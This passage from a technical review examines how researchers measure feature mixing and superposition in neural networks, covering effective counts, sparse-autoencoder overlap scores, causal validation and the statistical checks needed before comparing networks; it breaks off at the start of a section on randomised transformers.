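A low count sometimes reflects a simple mechanism. A layer that passes on only the sum of its inputs needs only one direction and can be explained in one sentence. But the pentagon network has a count of 2, while the network with one unit per feature is easier to read and has a count of 5. A toy network that keeps only two of the five features, each in its own unit with equal variance, also has a count of 2, so the count doesn't distinguish a network that mixes features from one that drops them.

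Redundancy can also lower the count. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of dispensable unit. Prunable units can be removed with little effect on the output, while redundant units have activations that are linear combinations of other units' activations. They constructed examples in which each property occurs without the other. In the small version below, *u* and *v* are uncorrelated signals with equal variance, and every network outputs *u*. Both counts are participation ratios.

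| Activations of the two units | Outgoing weights | Effective directions | Effective units by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, u | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u, v | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| u, u | 5, −4 | 1 | 1.98 |

The network with weights 5 and −4 has one effective direction, but removing either unit ruins its output. The network that carries *v* has two effective directions, one of which doesn't affect the output. Variance in a layer therefore may not matter to the computation, and researchers have to intervene on units to find out how many the output depends on. Removing units one at a time can still miss some that matter, because a unit may be dispensable only while its copy remains.

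Casper and colleagues then trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size. They estimated prunability from how many randomly chosen units they could remove while keeping 80% of the predicted labels the same. For redundancy, they used a threshold count, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. In ImageNet classifiers, each doubling of width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.2 to 3.9 and the number of redundant units by 1.8 to 2.2. In nearly all their experiments, at least one of these two numbers grew faster than the layer's width.

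This happened even when the networks memorised randomly assigned labels, a task with no general rule to learn. A falling proportion of effective units is therefore not evidence that a network has found a compact algorithm. The scale of the initial weights also shifted the balance between prunable and redundant units in otherwise identical networks, so two training recipes could differ in their effective unit counts only because they initialise the weights differently.

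Noise during training is another cause of redundancy. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, examined the eigenspectrum, the list of covariance eigenvalues from largest to smallest. They interpret a steep decline as a redundant code and a slow decline as a dense code that uses most available directions. In many layers, the *k*-th eigenvalue is roughly proportional to k⁻ᵇ. For 64 units whose eigenvalues follow this rule exactly, the participation ratio is 44.9 when *b* is 0.5, 13.8 when it is 1, and 2.5 when it is 2.

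Marshall and Kirchner varied dropout, a training method that switches off a random fraction of units. By their calculation, a code with no redundancy loses that fraction of its remaining information at every dropout layer. With 20% dropout, only 33% is left after five layers, whereas an error-correcting code could keep 80% of the original capacity through all five. In the image autoencoder they trained, more dropout generally produced a steeper eigenspectrum, as this argument predicts. Although the task stayed the same, the effective count fell because the network had to tolerate losing units.

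It is less clear whether such redundancy helps a reader. Marshall and Kirchner argue that a nearly optimal dense code could be very hard to interpret, and prove that for some specially built tasks no efficient method can decode the optimal code, given standard cryptographic assumptions. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training finds such codes. They also found that random mixtures of a layer's units explained more of the input's variance when dropout was higher, which suggests that redundant codes make some information easier to extract. But extracting information about the input falls well short of explaining what the network does with it.

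In GPT-2 XL, a language model, the eigenspectrum declined slowly in every layer, with *b* below 1. Marshall and Kirchner compared explanations of single neurons with explanations of random mixtures of neurons, scoring each explanation by how well a language model could use it to predict new activations. Scores for neurons were high in early layers, fell until about two thirds of the way through, and then recovered, while scores for mixtures did the reverse. These results are a reason to try several sets of axes, but we can't infer from them whether a lower effective count makes a layer more readable, because depth changes many things besides the eigenspectrum.

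The count also depends on how much a network has learned. Janik and Witaszczyk trained a 56-layer image classifier on tasks of varying difficulty, with five runs per task. In the last block of layers, the effective dimension was higher for harder tasks and rose during training. It was highest in the three networks that memorised random labels and lowest in the two that failed to memorise them. A low count can mean that a network has not learned the task, so it is essential to compare networks at similar performance. As the effective dimension rose, the on/off states of the units also became less dependent on one another. The identity would lead us to expect a change in this direction, although the study measured dependence using entropy rather than correlation.

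Redundancy also makes the individual weights partly arbitrary, and so harder to interpret. In the two-unit table, when both units output *u*, outgoing weights of 1 and 0 produce the same result as 5 and −4, or any other pair that adds up to 1. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) generalise this in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* with an effective parameter count, which in simple cases is the number of parameters minus the number that can vary freely without changing the network's behaviour. For these two weights, the count is 1. They propose that a description unaffected by such free choices is likely to be more interpretable, and offer some evidence that it would have sparser interactions. If they are right, a low count of directions means the layer may have a simpler description, but the reader still has to find it.

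Casper and colleagues came closest to testing the link between surplus units and readability. They generated images that strongly activated individual units in narrow and wide networks, and used the images' smoothness as a rough proxy for interpretability. Width mattered in some layers, but the narrow networks were not consistently more interpretable, even though they had proportionally fewer surplus units.

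## Measuring overlap between features instead of units

The pentagon network represents five features, but neither its average correlation of zero nor its count of two effective directions shows this. Overlap between features depends on the angles between their directions, so measuring it requires knowing those directions. A toy network's weights give them exactly, but in a real network an SAE has to estimate them, and its errors affect any overlap score.

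### Overlap when the features are known

Let W be the weight table of a toy network, with one row per hidden unit and one column per feature. Column Wᵢ is then the direction of feature *i*. The interference matrix WᵀW holds the dot product of every pair of columns. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths ‖Wᵢ‖², which show how strongly the network represents each feature. Each off-diagonal entry is the amount that one feature at full strength adds to another feature's output, before the subtraction and the ReLU. The quotation mark's row in the pentagon network is

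1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

which matches the weighted sums in the opening example. Feature dimensionality condenses such a row into one number, roughly the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature *i* itself. If every column has length 1, three simple arrangements give:

- Orthogonal set: 1 / 1² = 1
- Opposed pair (two features at opposite ends of one axis): 1 / (1² + (−1)²) = 0.5
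- Pentagon: 1 / (1² + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 0.4

The five pentagon scores add up to 2, the number of hidden units.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows that this formula can fail when columns differ in length. Its example has three features in two dimensions, with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.000001, 0.000001). The network barely represents the third feature, but that feature scores 1 because the formula's numerator and denominator are both about 2 × 10⁻¹².

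The problem comes from how this version of the formula is written. Elhage and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2022, rescaled Wᵢ to length 1 only in the denominator. Their score equals the one above multiplied by ‖Wᵢ‖², so the nearly absent feature gets about 2 × 10⁻¹² instead of 1. The two versions agree when all columns have length 1, but only the original always stays between 0 and 1. For example, perpendicular columns of length 0.5 each score 4 on the version above.

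The original scores also cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, so their sum is a useful check on published results. Bal trained toy networks with 20 hidden units and up to 160 features. When every feature was always active, all 160 scored above 0.9, the threshold for counting a feature as having its own dimension, although 20 dimensions can contain only 20 mutually perpendicular directions. Under the original formula, the average score could not have exceeded 20/160, or 0.125.

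When each feature was active on only 1% of inputs, all 160 scored about 0.08, which would normally mark them as absent. Bal checked the lengths and found an average ‖Wᵢ‖² of 1.40, so the network did represent them. Multiplying the score by this average gives about 0.11 on the original formula, which is close to the maximum average, so the features were sharing the space almost as efficiently as possible. Checking lengths is still worthwhile with the original formula, because a very short column that no other feature overlaps also scores 1.

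Undertraining can look like superposition too. A network with 20 features and 20 hidden units has enough dimensions to represent each feature separately. But when each feature was active on 1% of inputs, about 82% of the features appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, and none did after 8,000. Rare features take longer to learn, so two networks stopped at the same step can differ in measured overlap just because one is further from convergence.

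A simpler alternative is to report each feature's largest overlap with any other. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's. For *N* directions in *M* dimensions, the highest entanglement in the set can never be lower than the Welch bound:

√[ (N − M) / ((N − 1)M) ]

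For 12 features in four dimensions, the bound is 0.43, so an overlap of 0.43 should not count as a defect. Sometimes no arrangement can reach the bound. For five features in a plane, the bound is 0.61, but the lowest possible overlap is 0.81, which the pentagon achieves.

The same study trained small transformers with 12 features in four dimensions and varied how much training data some of the features received. As the underrepresented features became more common, their entanglement fell towards the level of the rest. A difference in overlap between two networks may therefore reflect their training data. The study then measured how accurately linear classifiers could detect toxic text from the activations of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters whose full set of features is unknown. This accuracy shows how easy one concept is to detect, not how much its direction overlaps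 with others.

### Whether recovered features do anything

Researchers usually check an SAE geometrically. If the true features are known, they count a feature as recovered when some SAE direction has a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. Bal tested whether directions that pass this check also have the effects they should. The toy network had 32 features and eight hidden units, and during training it dropped the ten least important features and kept 22. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 directions on its activations. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest coefficients for each input instead of penalising their size.

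Each matched pair of feature and SAE direction went through three tests:

1. **Firing.** Present the feature alone 500 times and count how often the matched direction has a non-zero coefficient.
2. **Ablation.** Set that coefficient to zero and compare the fall in the feature's output with the average change in the other outputs.
3. **Steering.** Present inputs without the feature, force the coefficient on, and compare the rise in the feature's output with the change in the others.

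With *k* = 4, the SAE recovered all 22 features, and the median ablation moved the intended output 134 times as much as the other outputs. But two of the matched directions never fired, even though their cosines with the true features were above 0.999. With *k* = 13, a deliberately poor setting, the SAE recovered 18 features, and three of the matches never fired.

The paper's abstract puts the share of recovered features in the poor SAE with no causal effect much higher, at up to 77%. That figure comes from an earlier run and is 17 of all 22 matched pairs, including those below a cosine of 0.90. Most of the pairs must have been below it, because that setting recovered only 11% of the features on average. The later run recovered 82%, after changes intended only to make the computation repeatable. The earlier recovery rate had a standard deviation of six percentage points across three training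 runs, so a jump this large is a reason to distrust any exact figure from the poor SAE.

All five silent matches in the later run involved opposed pairs. For example, features 1 and 8 pointed in almost exactly opposite directions (cosine −0.9998) and shared the same closest SAE direction. SAE coefficients cannot be negative, so this direction fired for feature 1 and never for feature 8. Forcing the direction's coefficient to a negative value still raised feature 8's output, 310 times as much as the other features' outputs. Somebody using the direction to monitor feature 8 would therefore see nothing, although it works well for steering that feature.

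Bal concludes that the SAE had learned one direction for the whole axis. The test does not quite establish this, because it kept only the closest match, regardless of the cosine's sign. Another of the 128 directions, pointing the right way but with a cosine slightly smaller in magnitude, may have fired for feature 8. For an SAE with non-negative coefficients, a better check would require a positive cosine, which would reject all five silent matches.

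Bal also ran the tests on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts defined by hand-written prompts. GPT-2 Small has no ground-truth directions for these concepts, so Bal used the average difference in activations between prompts with and without each concept, and lowered the required cosine to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of the seven matching SAE directions never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens. A single SAE direction was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It may be polysemantic, or the estimated concept directions may share something unrelated to their topics.

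### Counting features per unit

A count of directions based on the covariance matrix can never exceed the number of units, so it cannot detect superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* avoids this limit by applying the entropy count to SAE coefficients:

1. Train an SAE with more directions than the layer has units.
2. Run it on a large set of inputs and add up the magnitude of each direction's coefficient.
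3. Divide each direction's total by the sum of all the totals to get shares p₁, p₂, …
4. Calculate the effective number of features, F = exp(−Σ p ln p).
5. Divide by the number of units, *N*, to get ψ = F/N.

A ψ above 1 counts as superposition. If the five properties in the pentagon network are equally common and the SAE finds all of them, each has a share of 0.2, F is 5 and ψ is 2.5. If quotation marks account for 60% of the total and the other properties for 10% each, F falls to 3.4 and ψ to 1.7, although no weight in the network has changed. The paper's interpretation of F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference is too literal, because five features need five units for that, however unequally they occur.

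The next table compares the three measures on small networks, assuming that the features have equal lengths and shares and that the SAE gives each feature its own direction.

| Arrangement | Feature dimensionality | Largest overlap | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, one unit each | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same two features, rotated by 45 degrees | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two features 60 degrees apart, in two units | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
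| Opposed pair in one unit | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 0.4 | 0.81 | 2.5 |

None of the measures detects the polysemantic units in the rotated network, because rotation leaves the angles between features unchanged. ψ also doesn't reflect the overlap between the features 60 degrees apart, since it counts features without using their angles. Two opposed features overlap completely, and if an SAE used one direction for both, as Bal describes, ψ would be too low, at 1 instead of 2.

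To validate ψ, the researchers trained 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons, with sparsity ranging from almost none to almost total. They took reference values from each model's weights, then trained an SAE with 40 directions on its activations and calculated ψ from the SAE alone. The SAE values correlated with the reference values at r = 0.94. An older measure based on the total squared size of the weights failed at this stage, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 when the reference values ranged from 1 to 4.

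The validation is good evidence that ψ can separate networks with very different amounts of superposition, but weaker evidence that it can separate similar ones. A correlation of 0.94 leaves scatter of about a third of a standard deviation (√(1 − 0.94²) = 0.34), and that standard deviation comes from toy models covering nearly the whole range of sparsity. ψ could therefore easily rank two similar networks in the wrong order. A high correlation also doesn't show that the values are right, because a method that always returned twice the true value would have r = 1. The test didn't include networks with no features to find, which matters because SAEs can extract plausible features even from untrained networks.

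### How the SAE's settings change the result

The researchers measured how F depends on the SAE's size and sparsity penalty λ in networks with 64 hidden units. Each network had learned three tasks, which were to tell whether the sum of four particular bits was odd or even. The number of SAE directions ranged from half to 16 times the number of units. With λ of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the SAE grew. With λ = 0.01, F kept rising at every size tested, because the SAE split single features into finer and finer parts. With λ = 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

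F therefore depends partly on the SAE. The paper recommends comparing networks measured with identical settings, "making comparative rather than absolute interpretation most appropriate". Its results for Pythia-70M, a small language model, show why absolute values are hard to interpret. For the same 512-unit layer, the text reports 5,600 effective features and a figure caption reports 10,000.

Identical settings may still affect two networks differently. If one network's activations are ten times as large, its squared reconstruction errors are 100 times as large, while the penalty on the coefficients grows only tenfold. Using λ = 0.1 on that network is therefore equivalent to using 0.01 on the other, which is enough to move from the setting where F levels off to the one where it keeps growing. Rescaling both networks' activations to the same average size before training the SAEs removes this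 difference.

The sparsity penalty also distorts the shares, because it shrinks coefficients. When Bal kept each SAE's choice of active directions but readjusted their coefficients to minimise reconstruction error, the coefficients rose by 22.5% on average in an SAE with the standard penalty and hardly changed in a TopK SAE. The penalty takes a roughly constant amount from each coefficient, so weak features lose a larger proportion of their size and F comes out lower. If every coefficient shrank by the same proportion, the shares would not change.

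### What researchers have found with ψ

**Dropout.** Dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half in networks trained on the bit-sum tasks, most sharply in narrow ones. The researchers suggest that storing each feature redundantly across several units leaves less room for other features. If so, ψ falls while individual units become more polysemantic. Accuracy also fell, so the score may be lower at least partly because the networks had learned less.

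**Compiled programs.** Tracr converts a human-readable program into transformer weights. The researchers used it to build one network that reverses sequences and another that sorts them, then compressed their activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. The reversal network had about 12 effective features in 45 dimensions, so its ψ was about 0.3. Compression raised ψ towards 1 but never above it. Once the dimensions were fewer than the effective features, F fell and the network eventually stopped working.

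The likely reason is that these programs use most of their features on every input, so interference would do too much damage. The researchers had hoped to use the programs to test ψ at several known levels of superposition, but the networks never entered superposition. Transformers that learned the same tasks by ordinary training had the same effective counts, 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. The score therefore did not distinguish between networks compiled from a readable program and networks whose algorithm nobody had written down.

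A network groks when it first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly generalises to new ones. In a network learning addition modulo 53, the effective number of features dropped sharply when the network generalised, as one would expect if a compact rule replaced a table of memorised answers. The effective number of features also correlated at 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, another measure of a model's complexity. But these results come from one training run, and successive checkpoints resemble each other, so the correlation rests on much less independent evidence than the number of checkpoints suggests.

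**Adversarial training.** This method trains a network on inputs altered slightly to make it fail. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs, which implies that adversarial training should reduce it. The researchers tested this prediction on image classifiers of several designs and found that the direction of the effect depended on the task and the size of the network:

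| Condition | Effect of adversarial training on effective features |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Rise, up to double |
| Ten classes | Fall, by up to 60% |
| One hidden layer of 8 units | Fall, whatever the number of classes |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | Rise, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image network), early layers | Fall, by up to half |
| ResNet-18, deep layers | Rise, up to fourfold |

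The two-class and ten-class results come from networks of standard size. The researchers propose that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist the altered inputs, while a network without it has to drop some. Some results don't fit this explanation, because moderate adversarial training sometimes raised the count and stronger training then lowered it.

Earlier studies found that adversarially trained networks learn more interpretable features. If that holds in the cases where the effective count rises, a lower ψ cannot explain their interpretability. The researchers leave the question open because they did not measure interpretability. The adversarially trained GPT-2 Small that Elimadi studied had fewer active SAE features, but it is only one case, and another task or model size might have produced the opposite change.

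### Entanglement as a non-Gaussian output

Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, use "entanglement" for a property of a single neuron that requires no list of features. They record the neuron's weighted sum over many inputs, rescale it to mean 0 and variance 1, and measure how far its distribution is from a standard Gaussian:

WD = ∫₀¹ |Q(t) − G(t)| dt

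Q(t) is the value below which a fraction *t* of the neuron's rescaled outputs fall, and G(t) is the corresponding value for the Gaussian. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is the average distance values would have to move to turn one into the other. In the language model Llama-2-7B, a randomly chosen neuron scored 0.050 and one of the neurons labeled "highly entangled" scored 0.524.

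The connection to entanglement is that these neurons give very different outputs for similar inputs. A second score, mapping difficulty, measures this directly. For inputs xᵢ and xⱼ with outputs yᵢ and yⱼ, it is the average over all pairs of

(|yᵢ − yⱼ| / median output distance) / (‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ / maximum input distance)

The two scores correlate strongly. The argument for calling such neurons entangled is that when a network packs many features into few dimensions, some features point in similar directions and certain neurons have to distinguish between them.

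This differs from mixing several features in one unit, and the Wasserstein distance can rank units in the opposite order. A neuron that adds up 100 independent features of similar size is extremely polysemantic, but its output is nearly Gaussian, so it scores close to zero. A neuron that detects one feature perfectly, outputting 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, scores 0.54, slightly more than the Llama neuron chosen to illustrate high entanglement.

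The score predicts which neurons are hard to simplify. Sawmya and colleagues set most of the weights to zero in the 3% of neurons with the highest scores in each feed-forward layer of Llama-3-8B. This damaged the model far more than doing the same to random neurons, or to those with the largest weights or the most variable outputs. But a neuron that needs many of its weights could still have a simple role.

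In a follow-up study, *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) describe Wasserstein entanglement as complementary to several features sharing one neuron. They took the 1% of neurons with the highest Wasserstein distances in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and set only their negative weighted sums to zero. For comparison, they did the same to the 40% of neurons with the lowest distances, which harmed the model's overall text prediction about as much.

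Changing the high-scoring neurons greatly reduced accuracy on grammar tests, while changing the comparison neurons had little effect. On eight tests of other abilities, average error rose by about 4 percentage points when the high-scoring neurons were changed and by about 11 when the comparison neurons were changed. In Pythia 1.4B, Kong and colleagues examined one high-scoring neuron and found that the pairs of words it separated most were mainly grammatical, such as "for" and "the". Several other neurons had similarly clear roles, involving conjunctions or punctuation. A neuron can therefore score high on this kind of entanglement and still have a function that a reader can describe.

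### Scores based on labelled concepts

If researchers can label inputs with the concepts they care about, they can measure how well a set of features separates those concepts. The mean correlation coefficient takes each concept, finds the feature whose activation correlates with it most, and averages these best correlations. For *K* concepts z₁ to z_K and features fᵢ, it is

MCC = (1/K) · Σₖ maxᵢ corr(fᵢ, zₖ)

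A score of 1 means that every concept has a feature that tracks it perfectly. The score doesn't penalise a feature for tracking several concepts at once, which is the purpose of the disentanglement score. To calculate it, a researcher trains classifiers to predict each concept from the features and records Rᵢₖ, the share of feature *i*'s importance that belongs to concept *k*:

disentanglement of feature *i* = 1 + Σₖ Rᵢₖ log Rᵢₖ

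If the shares add up to 1 and the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts, the score runs from 0 to 1. With four concepts, a feature that helps predict only one scores 1, a feature equally useful for two scores 0.5, and a feature equally useful for all four scores 0. The score is equivalent to the entropy count, and 0.5 here corresponds to two effective concepts. A companion score, completeness, applies the same formula to the features that predict one concept, and is low when a concept is spread over many features.

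In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether good scores mean that someone can change one concept without affecting the rest. They generated about 382,000 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Disentanglement was high for all of the SAEs, meaning that most features predicted a single concept. Completeness was low, as a classifier generally needed about ten features to predict a concept as well as it could.

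They then took the feature that correlated best with each concept value, such as positive sentiment, and set it to five times its maximum activation. A classifier on the model's final layer measured the effect on every concept. They defined selectivity as

|effect on the intended concept value| / Σ |effects on the values of other concepts|

They had expected high selectivity because disentanglement was high. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the type of SAE and how strongly two of the concepts were correlated in the training sentences. In every case, the side effects added up to more than the intended effect on average. The sum covers seven to nine other values, so a selectivity of 0.3 means that a typical side effect was between a third and a half as large as the intended one. Selectivity was much higher for some individual concepts, reaching 1.29.

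When Mueller and colleagues steered two features together, the result was almost exactly the sum of steering each alone (R² of 0.98 or higher), so the side effects did not come from features interfering with each other. Each feature influenced several concepts further on in the network. One possible explanation is that features that detect a concept in the input often differ from those that control it in the output, so choosing features by correlation may select the wrong ones for steering.

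The test covers only four concepts in artificial sentences. It may also overstate side effects in ordinary use, because five times the maximum activation is far outside the normal range. Even so, it is direct evidence that a good disentanglement score does not prove separate mechanisms. The score shows which concepts a feature predicts, but explaining the mechanism also requires knowing which concepts the feature affects.

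## Checking that a small difference is not noise, bias or a confound

Correlations, effective counts and overlap scores are all estimates, so a researcher who finds a gap between two networks has to compare it with the gaps that come from changing only the inputs, the training run or the SAE.

### How finite samples distort correlations and counts

Suppose the units in a layer are Gaussian and independent, and a researcher measures them on *N* independent inputs. Every true correlation is zero, but the measured ones scatter around zero. Their expected square is 1/(N − 1), and their mean absolute value is about

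√(2 / πN)

The expected absolute correlation between two independent units is 0.056 when measured on 200 inputs, 0.025 on 1,000 and 0.008 on 10,000. Measuring one network on 200 inputs and another on 1,000 would therefore produce a gap of 0.031 even if the units in both layers were uncorrelated.

Using the same *N* for both networks removes this false gap, but noise can still hide a real one. If every pair of units has a true correlation of 0.02 in one layer and zero in another, the average absolute correlations measured on 200 inputs are about 0.059 and 0.056. The average squared correlation is easier to correct, because subtracting 1/(*N* − 1) removes most of the bias when the true correlations are small. Another option is to split the inputs into two halves, compute each pair's correlation in both, and average the product of the two over all pairs. The errors in the two halves are independent,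 so they cancel on average.

The participation ratio inherits the bias through the identity given earlier. For 512 independent units and 1,000 inputs, the expected squared correlation is 1/999, so the measured count is about

512 / (1 + 511/999) ≈ 339

although the true count is 512. With 5,000 inputs it would be about 465. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives an approximate rule, which for a layer recorded in full becomes

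1/measured ≈ 1/N + 1/true

The bias is small when the true count is far below *N*. For example, a true count of 18.2 comes out as 17.9 on 1,000 inputs.

The rule assumes that activations have similar overall size across inputs and across units, but the paper's corrected estimator doesn't. The bias comes from terms that multiply an input's activations by themselves, so the estimator averages only over products of activations from different inputs. The researchers tested it on Llama 3 with up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual formula greatly underestimated the dimensionality. It preserved the general rise and fall across layers but hid finer differences between them.

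Noise raises the effective unit count, as in the earlier example of 64 noisy copies. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) computes a participation ratio from each token's average state over many contexts, and errors in these averages also raise the ratio. The variance that causes these errors differed by a factor of 700 across training seeds and tended to be larger in better models, so no single correction would have worked for all of them. The remedy was again to split the data. The paper averages each token's states separately over two halves of the contexts, then computes the ratio from the covariance between the two sets of averages.

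### Why tokens are not independent samples

These formulas assume independent inputs, but tokens from one document are not independent. A text about tennis, for example, may keep certain units more active than usual throughout. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured this dependence in five language models by comparing activations a given number of tokens apart. The similarity decreased more slowly with distance in deeper layers. Part of it did not decrease, because each text has its own average activation.

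Such persistence makes chance correlations larger. If two unrelated units both stay high or low for long stretches, a few stretches that happen to coincide can produce a sizeable correlation. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* uses a variance formula that can be written as

variance of r ≈ (1/n) · [1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/n) · aₓ(k) · a_y(k)]

where *n* is the number of tokens and aₓ(k) is the correlation between one unit's activations *k* tokens apart. The effective sample size is about 1 divided by this variance.

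Suppose a researcher takes 500 tokens from each of 20 documents, and the document accounts for 20% of each unit's variance. By the same reasoning, these 10,000 tokens estimate a correlation only about as precisely as 480 independent tokens would. Longer excerpts would hardly help, since 20 documents could never match more than 500 independent tokens. For unrelated units, the expected absolute correlation is 0.037, compared with 0.008 if all 10,000 tokens were independent.

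Brain-scan researchers face the same problem. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) shows that autocorrelation biases the standard error of a correlation, and that Fisher's transformation then no longer stabilises the correlation's variance. Yavuz and Yanikoglu's redundancy index relies on that transformation, so it could report redundancy between unrelated units when computed on consecutive tokens.

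A simple precaution is to resample whole documents, not tokens, when estimating uncertainty. Both networks should also be measured on the same documents at the same token positions. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that the intrinsic dimension of activations rose steadily with token position in two language models, so a change in text length could be mistaken for a change in the network. Subtracting each document's average activation, as Cagnetta and Acevedo did in one analysis, removes the document-wide part of the dependence between tokens. But it also removes any real tendency of two units to respond to the same topics, which changes what the correlation measures.

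### Training runs as the unit of replication

Using more inputs improves the estimate for one network but doesn't show how much the value would vary if training started from different random weights. A claim about a training method needs several runs per method, each with its own random seed and contributing one value. Treating the 130,816 pairs of units in a 512-unit layer as separate observations would make almost any gap look significant. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of runs for reinforcement learning experiments, and the same calculation works for interpretability metrics.

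The following numbers are invented. A researcher trains five networks with a standard method and five with a new one. The mean absolute correlations are 0.142 and 0.135, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.008 in each group. The test statistic is

t = (0.142 − 0.135) / (0.008 · √(2/5)) ≈ 1.4

This gives a *p*-value of about 0.20. The 95% interval for the reduction in correlation runs from −0.005 to 0.019, so the data are compatible with a small increase, no change, or a reduction more than twice as large as the one observed.

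If the true reduction is 0.007, the number of runs per method needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level is about

2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.008 / 0.007)² ≈ 21

With five runs per method, the chance of a significant result is only about 23%. A gap has to reach about 0.012 to be significant with so few runs, so a significant result would also exaggerate the true effect.

The standard deviation is uncertain too. Its 95% interval, estimated from ten runs in two groups, is roughly 0.005 to 0.015, so the required number of runs could be from 10 to about 75 per method. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the variability, then calculating the number of runs needed to detect the smallest difference that matters. Using the difference observed in the pilot instead would carry its random error into that calculation.

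Pairing runs by seed can reduce the number needed. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) trained two designs of grid-world agent on the same 30 seeds and analysed the difference within each seed. In the invented example, about 11 pairs would be enough if the values from paired runs correlated at 0.5. Pairing helps only if the shared seed makes the two runs alike. Networks of different widths, for instance, cannot start from identical weights, so the pilot should check whether pairing reduces the variance.

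The grid-world study also separated variation between training runs from noise in the evaluation. For a metric measured on *m* independent samples of inputs, a simplified version of its formula is

V = σ²_seed + σ²_sample / m

where *V* is the variance of the difference within a pair of runs. More inputs shrink the second term, but only more training runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from the first.

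### Choosing among layers and metrics

A researcher who compares four metrics in each of 12 layers runs 48 tests. If no real difference exists, an average of 2.4 tests will still reach the 5% significance level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 91%. The tests usually aren't independent, because neighbouring layers resemble each other and several metrics use the same correlations, but the risk is still large.

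*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a test on BERT, a language model, with all its weights replaced by random ones. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through it and correlated many components of its activations with whether each review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment. The paper is named after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

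The simplest protection is to name one layer, one metric and one formula before looking at the results. Otherwise, the significance threshold needs correcting for the number of tests. Dividing 5% by 48 tests gives about 0.1% per test, which is safe but stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. Reporting all 48 results also lets readers see whether the chosen one is typical.

Correction for multiple tests removes the false findings in the BERT example, but it does not rule out effects that are real but unrelated to learning. Identifying such effects requires a null model, such as a randomised network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds, including networks with one block of weights randomised, partly trained checkpoints, and random rotations of the activations. Rotation is especially useful for unit correlations, because a score that looks the same after rotation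 is no evidence that the original units were special axes.

### Confounds and their controls

A difference can be larger than chance and still come from something other than feature mixing.

| Confound | How it can change a metric | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A network that has learned less may use fewer directions | Compare checkpoints with the same loss on test data |
| Width | A wider layer has a lower count as a share of its units, even at the same average squared correlation | Use equal widths, or draw the same number of units from each layer |
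| Activation scale | Scale affects covariances, absolute cutoffs and the SAE's sparsity penalty | Rescale activations before measuring them or training SAEs |
| Sparsity | Rarely active units cannot have strong negative correlations, and dead units drop out | Report live units, and compare units with similar firing rates |
| Training length | Rare features take longer to learn | Measure several checkpoints instead of only the last |
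| Number of features learned | A network can reduce overlap by dropping features | Test both networks for the same features, and compare overlap among those they share |

The complexity of the rule a network has to learn is another confound, because it can affect both the metric and how hard the mechanism is to explain. Elimadi's comparison of two versions of GPT-2 Small holds the architecture and width fixed, but not everything else in the table.

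*Sparse Transformer* (2026) controls for two confounds, loss and width, with a separate baseline for each. Its network lets only the most active neurons in a group fire. A language model described 100 of the network's neurons, then used each description to predict which new texts would activate that neuron. Average accuracy was 0.866, where guessing would give 0.5. An ordinary network with the same loss scored 0.605, and one with the same width scored 0.667, so neither lower loss nor greater width explains most of the gain. However, neither baseline matches both loss and width, and the networks also differ in how often their neurons fire.

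Comparing networks at equal accuracy can remove part of the effect under study. If a training method reduces mixing by helping the network learn faster, a comparison at equal loss will hide that benefit, while a comparison after the same amount of training will include it. Reporting both comparisons makes clear which effect a claim refers to.

### What randomised transformers score

The best-known null-model test of SAE scores comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which they revised in 2026. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each:

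- **Trained.** The ordinary model.
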